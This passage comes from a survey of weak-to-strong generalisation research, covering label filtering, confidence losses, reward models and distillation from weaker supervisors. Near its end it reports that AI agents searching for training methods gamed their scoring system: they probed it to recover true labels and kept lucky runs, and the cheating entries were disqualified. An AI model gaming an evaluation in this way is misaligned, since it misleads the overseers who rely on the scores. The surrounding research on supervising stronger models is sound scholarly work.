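Performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 7% to 121% for Llama 3 on GSM8K, and from 66% to 127% for DeepSeek on MATH. A PGR above 100% means the student outperformed the ceiling model, which was trained on the benchmark's reference solutions. A chat model's step-by-step solutions may be better training text than those reference solutions, so some of the improvement may have little to do with correcting errors.

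Filtering helped far more here than it did for Burns and colleagues. One likely reason is that a written solution has no soft label, so without a filter the student imitates a wrong solution as fully as a right one. Shi and colleagues' method produced much smaller gains on SciQ, where labels are probabilities. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 88.6% with naive finetuning, 89.4% after stage one and 89.7% after stage two.

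The results in the table come from the best thresholds the researchers tried, and finding those required true answers. The threshold greatly affects the results. On MATH, a stage-one threshold of 70% raised the Llama student 7.2 points above naive finetuning but left the DeepSeek student 0.4 points below it. DeepSeek did best with a threshold of 30%, probably because its supervisor was seldom consistent on such hard problems. When the researchers kept only the problems on which all ten answers agreed, the Llama student scored 22.6%, worse than its supervisor.

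Label accuracy kept rising as the threshold went up, so wrong labels can't explain this decline. The training set was getting easier and narrower. Its average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on MATH's scale of 1 to 5, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

Stage two restored much of the lost difficulty and variety, but it was less reliable than its best results suggest. On GSM8K, it improved the Llama student at all 16 threshold combinations. On MATH, it did so at only 4 of 15, and its best result beat stage one by only four problems out of 500. In a further MATH test with DeepSeek, about ten times as large, stage two helped at 9 of 10 combinations.

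The second filter was necessary. When the researchers added all of the Llama student's answers on GSM8K without checking their consistency, accuracy fell at three thresholds and stayed the same at the fourth.

### Predicting which labels are right

A model can be consistently wrong, so agreement between its answers is an imperfect sign of accuracy. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead train a small network to predict whether an answer is correct, using the supervisor's internal activations at the answer's last token. They train this network on a dataset with true labels, then use it to score the supervisor's answers on other datasets without true labels. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers.

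For general knowledge, the network learned from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then scored answers on five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the student's average accuracy in per cent. The supervisors' accuracy was 43.1% (OLMo2) and 52.6% (Qwen3).

| Training labels | OLMo2, 1B supervising 13B | Qwen3, 0.6B supervising 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
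| Weak labels with the highest confidence | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Weak labels with the highest predicted accuracy | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| True labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence hardly helped, as Burns and colleagues had found. Training on labels selected by predicted accuracy worked almost as well as training on true labels. Across eight pairs of models, the difference was not statistically significant in five, while the filtered labels did significantly better in one and the true labels in two. About 98% of the labels that the filter kept for the Qwen3 supervisor were correct. If these labels were mostly for easy questions, losing the hard ones did little harm on these benchmarks.

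In mathematics, the small network learned from MATH and scored solutions to harder problems. Only 69% of the selected answers were right, but students trained on them still beat students trained on randomly chosen answers by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

The method depends on true labels for a related task. It worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Using it to supervise a superhuman system would therefore take the same leap of faith that Leike described.

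Lang and colleagues' selective method trains the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly, whatever label the supervisor gives. They had the student answer science exam questions from the ARC dataset, marked each answer right or wrong using the true labels, and trained a classifier on the results.

When the estimated probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise the weak label stays, but the researchers adjust it slightly towards the labels of similar questions in the same batch:

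$$\text{new label} = 0.9 \times \text{weak label} + 0.1 \times \text{weighted average of the batch's labels}$$

Questions with more similar internal representations get more weight in the average. If a question is labelled 0.4 and its neighbours are very similar questions with labels near 1, its label becomes about 0.46.

The selective method had the highest accuracy in all six comparisons, which used the same models and datasets as the loss comparison in the confidence loss section.

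| Supervisor and dataset | Naive finetuning | Best of the other losses | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 72.0 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 88.1 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 80.9 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 81.4 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

With the confidence loss, a student trained on GPT-2's labels for BoolQ performed worse than its supervisor. The selective method avoided this, possibly because it uses the student's answers only where the classifier expects them to be right, but it recovered only 15% of the performance gap.

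Part of the improvement comes from the extra true labels rather than the selection. In a control experiment with the Qwen supervisor, Lang and colleagues trained the classifier alongside the student but didn't use it to change any labels. Training it this way was enough to improve on naive finetuning by 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA, while the full method gained about 2.5 on each. Training a model to judge its own answers to science questions seems to help with similar tasks even if nobody uses those judgements.

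The classifier also worked less well on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers measured how often it scored a question the student could answer above one the student couldn't, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on ARC reached 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K it reached only 48%, compared with 69% for a classifier trained on GSM8K. Lang and colleagues describe the transfer as promising, but it did not extend from science questions to mathematics.

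### Giving implausible labels less weight

A loss function can do something similar without any separate classifier. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed one for image datasets in which some labels are wrong. If *s*<sub>*y*</sub> is the student's probability for the labelled class, the loss is

$$L_q = \frac{1-s_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

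As *q* approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log *s*<sub>*y*</sub>. At *q* = 1 it is 1 − *s*<sub>*y*</sub>, half the mean absolute error.

For two classes, cross-entropy pushes the student's log-odds towards the label with a strength of 1 − *s*<sub>*y*</sub>, where *s*<sub>*y*</sub> is the probability the student gives that label. The push is therefore strongest for the labels the student finds least likely. Generalised cross-entropy multiplies this strength by *s*<sub>*y*</sub><sup>*q*</sup>, which is close to zero when the student finds the label very unlikely.

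| Student's probability for the label | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, *q* = 0.7 | Pull, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Like reverse KL, the loss therefore leaves a confident student's disagreements almost untouched.

In theory, if random errors are spread evenly over the classes and aren't too common, the classifier with the lowest mean absolute error on the true labels also has the lowest on the noisy ones. But training is slow, because this loss gives little weight to any label the network hasn't yet learned, including correct ones. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and Sabuncu found that a network trained with mean absolute error peaked at 38% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 40% in seven. Values of *q* between 0 and 1 are a compromise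 between the two losses.

They also proposed a truncated version that works as a filter. When the student's probability for a label is at or below a threshold, the loss is constant and the example has no effect on training. Using this filter from the start would discard most of the data, because an untrained network assigns nearly every label a low probability. The network therefore has to learn something from the labels before its probabilities can be used to filter them.

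Burns and colleagues tried generalised cross-entropy and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu's analysis of this loss assumes that label errors don't depend on the input once the true class is known, but a weak supervisor's errors do. A student that has learned to copy those errors will assign them high probability, so the loss won't give them less weight.

### Retraining on the student's confident examples

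The same loss did help in a study of misleading cues in images. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied data in which most examples share a feature unrelated to the task. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Birds on the other background form the minority group, and a model that relies on the background will misclassify them.

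Their theory covers linear regression with two pretrained models whose features could both represent the task exactly. The supervisor's features mix the relevant information with the background more than the student's do. Let *η*<sub>sup</sub> be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, *η*<sub>weak</sub> its share of the data that the supervisor labels, and *η*<sub>test</sub> its share of the test data. When the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful, their errors are proportional to

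$$\text{supervisor: } p + m\,(\eta_{\text{test}}-\eta_{\text{sup}})^2 \qquad\quad \text{student: } 1 + m\,(\eta_{\text{weak}}-\eta_{\text{sup}})^2$$

Here *p* is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the supervisor uses, and *m* measures how far apart the two groups are in those features.

The student always does better than its supervisor if the minority's share of the weakly labelled data, *η*<sub>weak</sub>, equals its share of the supervisor's training data, *η*<sub>sup</sub>, but may not if the shares differ. Suppose *p* is 3, *m* is 50, and the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's training data and half of the test data. The supervisor's error is then 3.5. The student's error is 1 if the minority also makes up 40% of the weakly labelled data, but 5.5 if it makes up only 10%.

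The supervisor's predictions are most reliable on a mixture of groups like the one it trained on. A student that ignores the background learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the labelled data, and that average is less reliable when the mixture is different. Balancing the unlabelled data can therefore be harmful if the supervisor trained on unbalanced data.

Liu and colleagues tested this with ten pairs of models from a set of five pretrained image models, training only a classification layer on top of each. Besides Waterbirds, they used BFFHQ (faces, where age and gender are correlated), ImageNet-9 (objects and backgrounds) and their own dataset, in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. When the supervisors were trained on unbalanced data, balancing the unlabelled images reduced the average gain in 32 of 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the supervisors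 were trained on balanced data, adding minority examples to the unlabelled images increased the gain in 36 of the 40.

One method for improving the student when the two mixtures differ is to retrain it after ordinary weak-to-strong training. The retraining uses only the examples on which the student is most confident, with the supervisor's labels for them, and a generalised cross-entropy loss. The method doesn't need to know which group an example belongs to.

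Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 tests. The mean relative improvement over the ordinary student was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on the cats and dogs, and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose by 21% in relative terms. The researchers chose the share of examples to keep and the value of *q* by trying many combinations, a search that would be difficult without true labels.

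Selecting the examples mattered more than changing the loss in most cases. Retraining on all the examples would have lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and returning to ordinary cross-entropy would have lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Burns and colleagues found no effect from changing the loss, but they applied it to weak labels in general, including those on which the student was uncertain. In Liu and colleagues' subset, the student gives one answer a high probability on nearly every example. When that answer matches the label, the two losses act almost identically, but when it differs, generalised cross-entropy almost eliminates the label's influence. The loss therefore works as a second filter, applied where the student's prediction is most likely to be reliable. This may not be the only reason for the different results, since the tasks and training methods also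 differed.

When the supervisor had trained on unbalanced data, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, so filtering made the training set less balanced. Accuracy on the minority group still rose. The discarded minority examples had less reliable labels, and the student could apparently classify minority images using what it learned from the majority. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, students that saw too few hard problems did not make up for the missing ones.

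### The limits of rewriting labels

The strong model can also rewrite the weak labels before it trains on them. In *label refinement*, a developer puts several weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt, asks the model for a new answer to each question, and finetunes it on the new answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this could ever produce fully correct labels.

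In their model, a language model's answers are a mixture of several hidden *concepts*, such as different personas. The strong model can already answer correctly under each concept but mixes the concepts in the wrong proportions, while the supervisor has the right proportions but flawed answers under each concept. An ideal student would combine the strong model's answers with the supervisor's proportions.

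When the strong model sees weakly labelled examples, it tries to infer which concept they came from. Let *q*(*j*) be the right proportion for concept *j*, and *P*(*k*|*j*) the probability that the strong model infers concept *k* from examples that came from *j*. For a given question, the refined labels use concept *k* in the proportion

$$\hat q(k) = \sum_j q(j)\,P(k\,|\,j)$$

Suppose every answer should come from a helpful persona, and the strong model recognises this persona from the examples 90% of the time. Then 10% of the refined labels will come from another persona, however many are collected. Putting more examples in each prompt makes this mistake rarer but doesn't generally eliminate it. When the strong model corrects one label at a time, the weight it gives to a wrong concept (here, a wrong persona) shrinks exponentially with the squared difference between the answers expected under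 the wrong and right concepts. So the remaining error can be small if the concepts are easy to tell apart.

Training directly on the weak labels also falls short in this model. The researchers treat it as fitting a mixture of the strong model's original answers and the weak labels, both of which are biased. They state a lower bound on the resulting error, but it doesn't account for biases in opposite directions, which could cancel. The safer conclusion is that the mixture is right only by coincidence. This is consistent with the misfit theorems, which guarantee only that the student improves on its supervisor.

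Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that reaches the right answer with unlimited data. It estimates the strong model's concepts from that model's outputs, estimates their proportions from the weak labels, and matches the strong model's concepts to the supervisor's. This requires the concepts to be statistically distinguishable, and each of the supervisor's flawed concepts to resemble its correct counterpart more than any other. The researchers call the procedure idealised and doubt that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

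They tried a simple version on teaching GPT-4o mini a persona, using weak labels from four small open models. They grouped the strong model's own outputs into clusters, found the cluster most similar to the weak labels, and finetuned the model on that cluster, so it never trained on the weak labels themselves. The model learned the persona and kept its accuracy. Training on the weak labels reduced its accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The strong model had just two personas, one desirable and one not, so finding the right cluster was much easier than it would be for most tasks.

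## Reward models, chess moves and generated text

Most of the methods so far were designed for tasks with a few fixed answers. AI assistants generate text, and developers train them with reward models that score it. For both text generation and reward modelling, it is harder to define when a student disagrees with its supervisor and to encourage only the useful disagreements.

### Disagreement between texts

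The auxiliary confidence loss converts the student's predictions into hard labels, "yes" for half of each batch and "no" for the other half. A chess position can have dozens of legal moves and a mathematics problem has endless possible written solutions, so no threshold could split the student's answers into two such halves.

Agreement is also harder to measure. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a word problem in which Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. A small model left out the doubling and answered 15. A larger model wrote two correct solutions, one using arithmetic and the other algebra. Both reached 25 but they share few words, so comparing texts token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) doesn't show whether a student has corrected its supervisor.

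Training on tokens creates a further problem, because a student finetuned on a written solution learns to predict each token from the supervisor's earlier tokens. Once the small model has left out the doubling and written "10 + 5 =", the right continuation is 15, and any student that can add will predict it confidently. A loss that rewards confidence at each token would therefore mostly reinforce the student's agreement with a wrong solution. The product loss would avoid the need to balance batches, but it would have the same problem.

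### Reward modelling

A reward model reads a conversation and a possible reply, and outputs a number for how good the reply is. Burns and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of replies that people had compared. If the two replies score *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, the predicted probability that a person prefers the second is

$$P(\text{second preferred}) = \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

where *σ* is the logistic function. Scores of 0.2 and 1.2, for example, give a probability of 73%. The weak supervisor is a smaller reward model, and this probability is its weak label.

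Each comparison has only two possible answers, and a developer can balance them exactly by showing every pair in both orders. The number of classes therefore can't explain why naive finetuning recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Burns and colleagues list this as an open question.

They improved the result by finetuning the student before it saw any weak labels. In this step, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the comparison data, without being told which replies people had preferred. The replies included those that people had ranked worst, so this step shouldn't have revealed the preferences. They wanted to make the features that matter for the task more prominent inside the student. Earlier research had found that a model trained to predict the text of online reviews came to represent their sentiment clearly.

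This extra training raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The strong ceiling model had the same extra training, so the gain doesn't come only from comparing a better student with an unchanged ceiling. PGR still rose when the supervisors had the extra training too.

The method changes what the student can easily learn from the labels, without changing the labels or the loss. It resembles how Li and colleagues initialised a CLIP classifier from the names of its classes. But some of the replies came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have learned from better text than would be available for a superhuman task.

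When the researchers also stopped training at the ideal point, PGR reached about 30% to 40%. Finding that point requires true labels. Without them, PGR would be perhaps 20% to 30%, judging by the earlier figures.

These results show how often a reward model picks the preferred reply. An assistant trained against the reward model may learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues didn't train such an assistant, and they list the reward model's robustness to this training as another open question. A student with good PGR could still be a poor reward model if its remaining errors are easy to exploit.

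### Chess and intermediate models

In the chess task, the models received the moves leading to a position and generated the next move. The supervisor labelled each of 50,000 puzzles with only the move it gave the highest probability, so the student received no probabilities for the alternatives.

With the smallest supervisors, larger students disagreed with their supervisor more often than smaller students did, but solved hardly any more puzzles. In many of the extra disagreements, the student must have replaced one wrong move with another or rejected a right one.

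The students had seen many chess games in pretraining and could already solve some of the puzzles, but some students solved fewer after finetuning on labels from a much weaker supervisor. PGR doesn't show this harm because it compares the student only with its supervisor and the ceiling. If a supervisor solves 30% of puzzles and finetuning lowers its student's score from 50% to 40%, PGR is still positive.

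Naive finetuning worked better when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues therefore tried *bootstrapping*, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises the next. They used two intermediate model sizes before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off as it had before.

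Bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. According to the researchers, this is because chess was the only setting where PGR fell as the gap between the models grew, so replacing a large step with several small ones was worthwhile only there.

This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose every student recovers the same share *p* of the gap, however large it is. A student with ceiling *c* and a supervisor of accuracy *w* then reaches

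$$(1-p)\,w + p\,c$$

The last student in a chain has a more accurate supervisor than the first, so *w* is higher and the student should do better. If *p* is 10% and the ceilings rise in three equal steps, the chain should recover about 19% of the whole gap instead of 10%. The reward modelling experiments didn't show this improvement, but they were preliminary and could have missed a small one. The intermediate models may have been worse supervisors than expected from their accuracy, because they had inherited errors with patterns that the next student could also learn.

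If so, removing errors between steps should help. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used their filter, which predicts whether each label is right, in a similar chain where each student supervises the next, and they report that the gains compounded along the chain.

### Training against the supervisor's solutions

Yang and colleagues tested weak supervision on written solutions to mathematics problems, with Llama 2 70B as the student and Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B as the supervisors. They first trained the supervisors on correct solutions, then gave the student only a second set of problems and the supervisors' attempts at them.

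Naive finetuning could make the student worse than its supervisor. On the MATH benchmark, Gemma 2B scored 11.6% and the student it supervised scored 10.0%. Somerstep and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

Yang and colleagues limited the student's imitation of its supervisor in two stages. In stage one, the student solved each problem itself, with four of the supervisor's solutions in its prompt as examples. The researchers kept the problems on which both models reached the same final answer, even if their reasoning differed, then finetuned the student on both models' solutions.

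In stage two, the student solved each problem several times. If enough of its solutions reached the same answer, the researchers treated that answer as correct. When the supervisor's answer was different, they paired the supervisor's solution with one of the student's and marked the student's as better. When the supervisor's answer was the same, they marked its solution as better than a student solution with a less common answer. They then trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred solution in each pair more probable relative to the other.

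The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with Gemma 2B as the supervisor.

| Model and training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 25.2 |
| Student, naive finetuning | 29.0 |
| Student, four weak solutions in the prompt and no finetuning | 56.5 |
| Student after stage one | 56.0 |
| Student after stage two | 64.5 |

Prompting alone gave most of the method's advantage over naive finetuning. After naive finetuning, the student solved problems about as badly as its supervisor, but prompting it with four examples was enough to produce much better solutions. Stage one did not improve on prompting, although another version of it reached 60.1%. Stage two added 8.5 points with this supervisor and between 2.6 and 3.6 points with the other two.

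The supervisor's mistakes were useful as examples of what to avoid. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, stage two raised accuracy by 3.6 points. When the researchers built the pairs entirely from the student's own solutions, accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

On the harder MATH problems, DPO reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 2.6 points with all three supervisors. The student's most common answer was less reliable on these problems, so more of the preferred solutions were wrong. A related method called ORPO raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500.

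The researchers also used Llama 3 8B Instruct to supervise Llama 3 70B on OlympicArena, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Their method scored 15.7%, compared with 12.5% for naive finetuning and 11.8% for the supervisor. The advantage over naive finetuning was ten questions out of 313.

### When copying the reasoning helps

Imitation can help when the supervisor has a skill that the student has not yet been trained to use. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, 2025) used small Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. They finetuned larger models to copy this reasoning, without any term to discourage imitation.

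One student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 60.2% of 500 MATH problems before this training. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts would have raised its score to 80.2%. The table shows its scores after copying two smaller supervisors.

| | 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor | 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's own accuracy | 32.2% | 59.0% |
| Student trained on all its solutions | 52.0% | 71.2% |
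| Student trained only on solutions with correct answers | 69.2% | 79.0% |

Copying everything from the larger supervisor improved the student by 11 points. The student apparently learned how to set out a long solution and could do so better than its supervisor. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a supervisor's ability to reason in well-organised steps matters more than its size or accuracy.

The supervisor's errors still did harm. When the student copied all the solutions from the smallest supervisor, it finished 8 points below its starting accuracy. Yuan and colleagues' measure of recovery, like PGR, uses the supervisor's accuracy as its baseline, so this student still counts as having recovered 41% of the gap.

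The paper's main claim is that weak supervision recovered close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. The student that achieved this reached 79.0%, but selecting its training solutions required the true answers. Without that selection, the same supervisor's student recovered 58% of the gains.

### Copying what training changed

A supervisor's text reflects what it learned about the task, but also its general limitations. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing a small chat model before and after preference training. If *p*<sub>before</sub> and *p*<sub>after</sub> are the probabilities that the two versions give to a possible next token, its score is

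$$\log p_{\text{after}} - (1-\alpha)\log p_{\text{before}}$$

The method generates a reply one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest score. It ignores any token whose probability after training is less than a tenth of the most probable token's. At *α* = 1, the score depends only on the trained version. Lower values of *α* favour tokens that training made more probable.

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.5 both before and after training, while another's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3. At *α* = 0.5, their scores are about −0.35 and −0.05. The method chooses the second token, although the trained supervisor still assigns the first a higher probability.

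The student first learns to reproduce the resulting replies. It then trains with DPO on pairs in which the contrastive reply is always preferred to the student's own. Yang and colleagues did the reverse when the two models disagreed. The method limits imitation of the weak supervisor only through the choice of text the student learns to reproduce.

The researchers tested it with three-billion-parameter supervisors on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model compares each reply with one from a reference model. The table gives the average of four win rates, in per cent.

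| Training | Qwen2.5 7B student | Llama 3 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Naive finetuning on the trained supervisor's replies | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| Finetuning on contrastive replies | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive replies, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Training with the confidence loss left both students about 10 points worse off than no training. Contrastive replies helped much more than the supervisor's ordinary ones. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when GPT-5 judged the replies and when people rated a tenth of them. On seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, the final contrastive students stayed within one point of their starting scores, while naive finetuning lowered scores by up to 5.6 points.

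These supervisors were smaller than the students but scored higher on the benchmarks. After preference training, the Qwen supervisor scored 37.8%, above its student's initial 35.2%, and the Llama supervisor was also ahead of its student. The supervisors' training preferences came from a reward model with eight billion parameters, at least as large as either student. The experiment is therefore better evidence that preference training can transfer between models than that a weak model can supervise a strong one.

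Several methods from 2026 also transfer what a small model learned instead of its whole behaviour. *Allspark* (2026) describes Direct-OPD, which rewards the student's own text using the ratio between the small model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the difference between a better and a worse small model's predictions to the student's original predictions, and trains the student towards the result.

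Both methods train the student on text it writes itself. In the roommates problem, a student that had correctly doubled Bob's ten roommates would receive feedback on the rest of its own solution, rather than having to learn how to continue one that had already gone wrong.

An older method, weak-to-strong search, leaves the large model's weights unchanged. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as a search in which the large model proposes text and the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model guides which text is chosen. The supervisor's errors can still affect the large model's output, but the model can't learn them permanently.

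*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) gives the weak model an even smaller role. The student learns by reinforcement learning, with a program checking its answers, and the change in the weak model from its training only adjusts the size of the student's updates. In one example, the method favoured the student's direct calculation even though the weak model's training had favoured a valid but longer route to the answer.

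The researchers also compared writing styles on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A student trained by ordinary distillation wrote more like the weak model in all five categories they measured, whereas one trained with their method wrote more like a student trained by reinforcement learning alone. So the student can learn from a weaker model without copying how it writes. But the method depends on a program that recognises right answers, which people wouldn't have for work they can't judge themselves.

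### Methods found by AI agents

The Claude agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment searched for training methods on another preference task. Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat supervised Qwen3 4B Base in judging which of two chat replies was better, and the final tests included data from sources not used in training. The human researchers, whose best PGR was 23%, had tuned four approaches:

- training on all the weak labels
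- training only on the most confident ones
- drawing out the student's own judgements without labels
- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor

The agents reached a PGR of 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They did best when each began with a different, loosely described research direction. Without these different starting points, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the performance gap as the human researchers.

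Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | PGR on chat preferences | Use of the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 93% | For a short first round of training, then not at all |
| Estimating label errors | 78% | Combined with the student's own judgement to make new labels |
| Overlap filter | 75% | Only the half that best fit patterns in the student's internal representations |
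| Confidence curriculum | 68% | The more confident half first, then all of them at a lower learning rate |
| Learnability smoothing | 62% | Replaced by the student's predictions, with less certainty for examples it learned little from |

The consistency search uses the fact that swapping two replies should reverse the answer, which can be checked without labels. The method first finds a pattern in the student's activations that behaves this way, and uses the weak labels to decide which end of the pattern means "better". The student then trains briefly on the weak labels, mostly those that agree with the pattern. Next, the method tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make its answers both confident and consistent when the replies are swapped. The method combines the predictions of 16 students trained this way.

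Showing the student every pair of replies in both orders can replace the method's step of splitting each batch in half. A student that prefers the same reply in either order will choose the first one shown exactly half the time, so the developer doesn't have to set a threshold. This works only for comparisons.

The second method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, and the student's own probability for A is 0.2. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, whichever reply is better, the new label for A is

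$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} \approx 0.27$$

If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the new label is 0.83. The calculation has the same form as the product loss, but the method estimates the supervisor's reliability instead of using its stated confidence. It then trains the student on the new labels and repeats the estimate with the student's improved predictions.

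The two most successful of these methods let the student overrule the weak labels, which fits the principle of imitating less. The other three fit it less clearly. The overlap filter keeps labels that are easy to predict from the student's representations, which could include errors that follow a simple rule. The confidence curriculum ends by training on every weak label. Wen and colleagues compared the methods by PGR and didn't report agreement, so the results don't show how much of each improvement came from copying fewer errors.

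The agents also exploited the scoring system. Some changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the true label. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and on the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found. Even without cheating, choosing the best of many attempts by their true scores would tend to make the 97% too high.

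New tasks are therefore a better test. The researchers could adjust the methods' settings for these tasks but couldn't change the methods themselves. The agents' best method worked on both mathematics and code. Their second method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the judgements it relied on heavily, those the student made before training, were much poorer. A method that gives the student's judgements more weight than the supervisor's can fail when the student's are too poor.

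According to Wen and colleagues, the unsuccessful test on Claude Sonnet 4 used the method that estimates label errors, which had recovered 78% on chat preferences. This was not the agents' most effective method, although Anthropic's announcement describes it that way, so the result doesn't show whether the best method would work at that scale. In a later experiment by Anthropic on a different problem, correcting failures such as deception, the agents' best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

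## When departing from the supervisor makes the student worse

The Claude agents' failure on code shows a risk in every method that encourages a student to depart from its supervisor. These methods depend on the assumption that when the two disagree, the student is more often right about what the supervisor intended.

On a two-class task, the student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor exactly when it is the more accurate of the two. This can be true over a whole test but false for part of it. Suppose a test has 900 questions on familiar topics, where the student is right 90% of the time, and 100 on an unfamiliar topic, where it is right 40% of the time. The supervisor is right 70% of the time on both. The student's overall accuracy is 85%, well above the supervisor's, but neither this figure nor performance gap recovered (PGR) shows that the student does worse than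 chance on the unfamiliar topic.

### Entrenching the student's own mistakes

In self-training, a model trains on its own predictions. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studied image classifiers that had true labels for only some of their training images. Each classifier predicted labels for the other images and trained on those predictions. Training on a wrong prediction made the classifier more confident in its mistake and less likely to change its answer later, which is called *confirmation bias*.

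With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, plain self-training had an error rate of 11.4%. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels and so makes it less confident, reduced this to 7.2%. With only 500 labelled images, the error rate was 32.1% even with mixup. Each batch of 100 images contained about one true label, so the classifier's own predictions dominated its training. To counter this, the researchers included a minimum number of images with true labels in every batch.

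*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that confirmation bias rises abruptly as true labels become scarce. In *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023), a model that kept training on its own answers to the test images could become less accurate after it had seen enough of them.

Unlike these classifiers, a weak-to-strong student starts with knowledge from pretraining and has a label from its supervisor on every example. On the language tasks in the OpenAI study, these protections were enough for the auxiliary confidence loss to help far more often than it hurt. But weak labels protect the student less well than true ones would. The confidence loss has two stable points, so a student that is wrong when the warm-up ends can stay wrong even when its supervisor is right.

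Arazo and colleagues found that lowering the model's confidence and showing it true labels more often helped, whereas the confidence loss raises confidence and uses no true labels. Their training also rewarded confident predictions, so confidence isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when nothing independent of the student corrects its errors.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

Jeon and colleagues trained supervisors on one kind of data and had them label another. Their reason was that supervisors can face unfamiliar data, as when a radiologist who is used to one scanner misreads images from another. On satellite images from a different period, the supervisor was right 26.2% of the time and its naively finetuned student 25.7%.

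Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and lets the student learn how much to rely on each. If *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the label from supervisor *i*, the student trains on

$$\sum_i \theta_i\, w_i, \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1$$

Training alternates between adjusting the student's output layer and adjusting the weights *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>. The supervisors differ only in their random seeds, but their accuracy varies much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so it matters which one the student follows.

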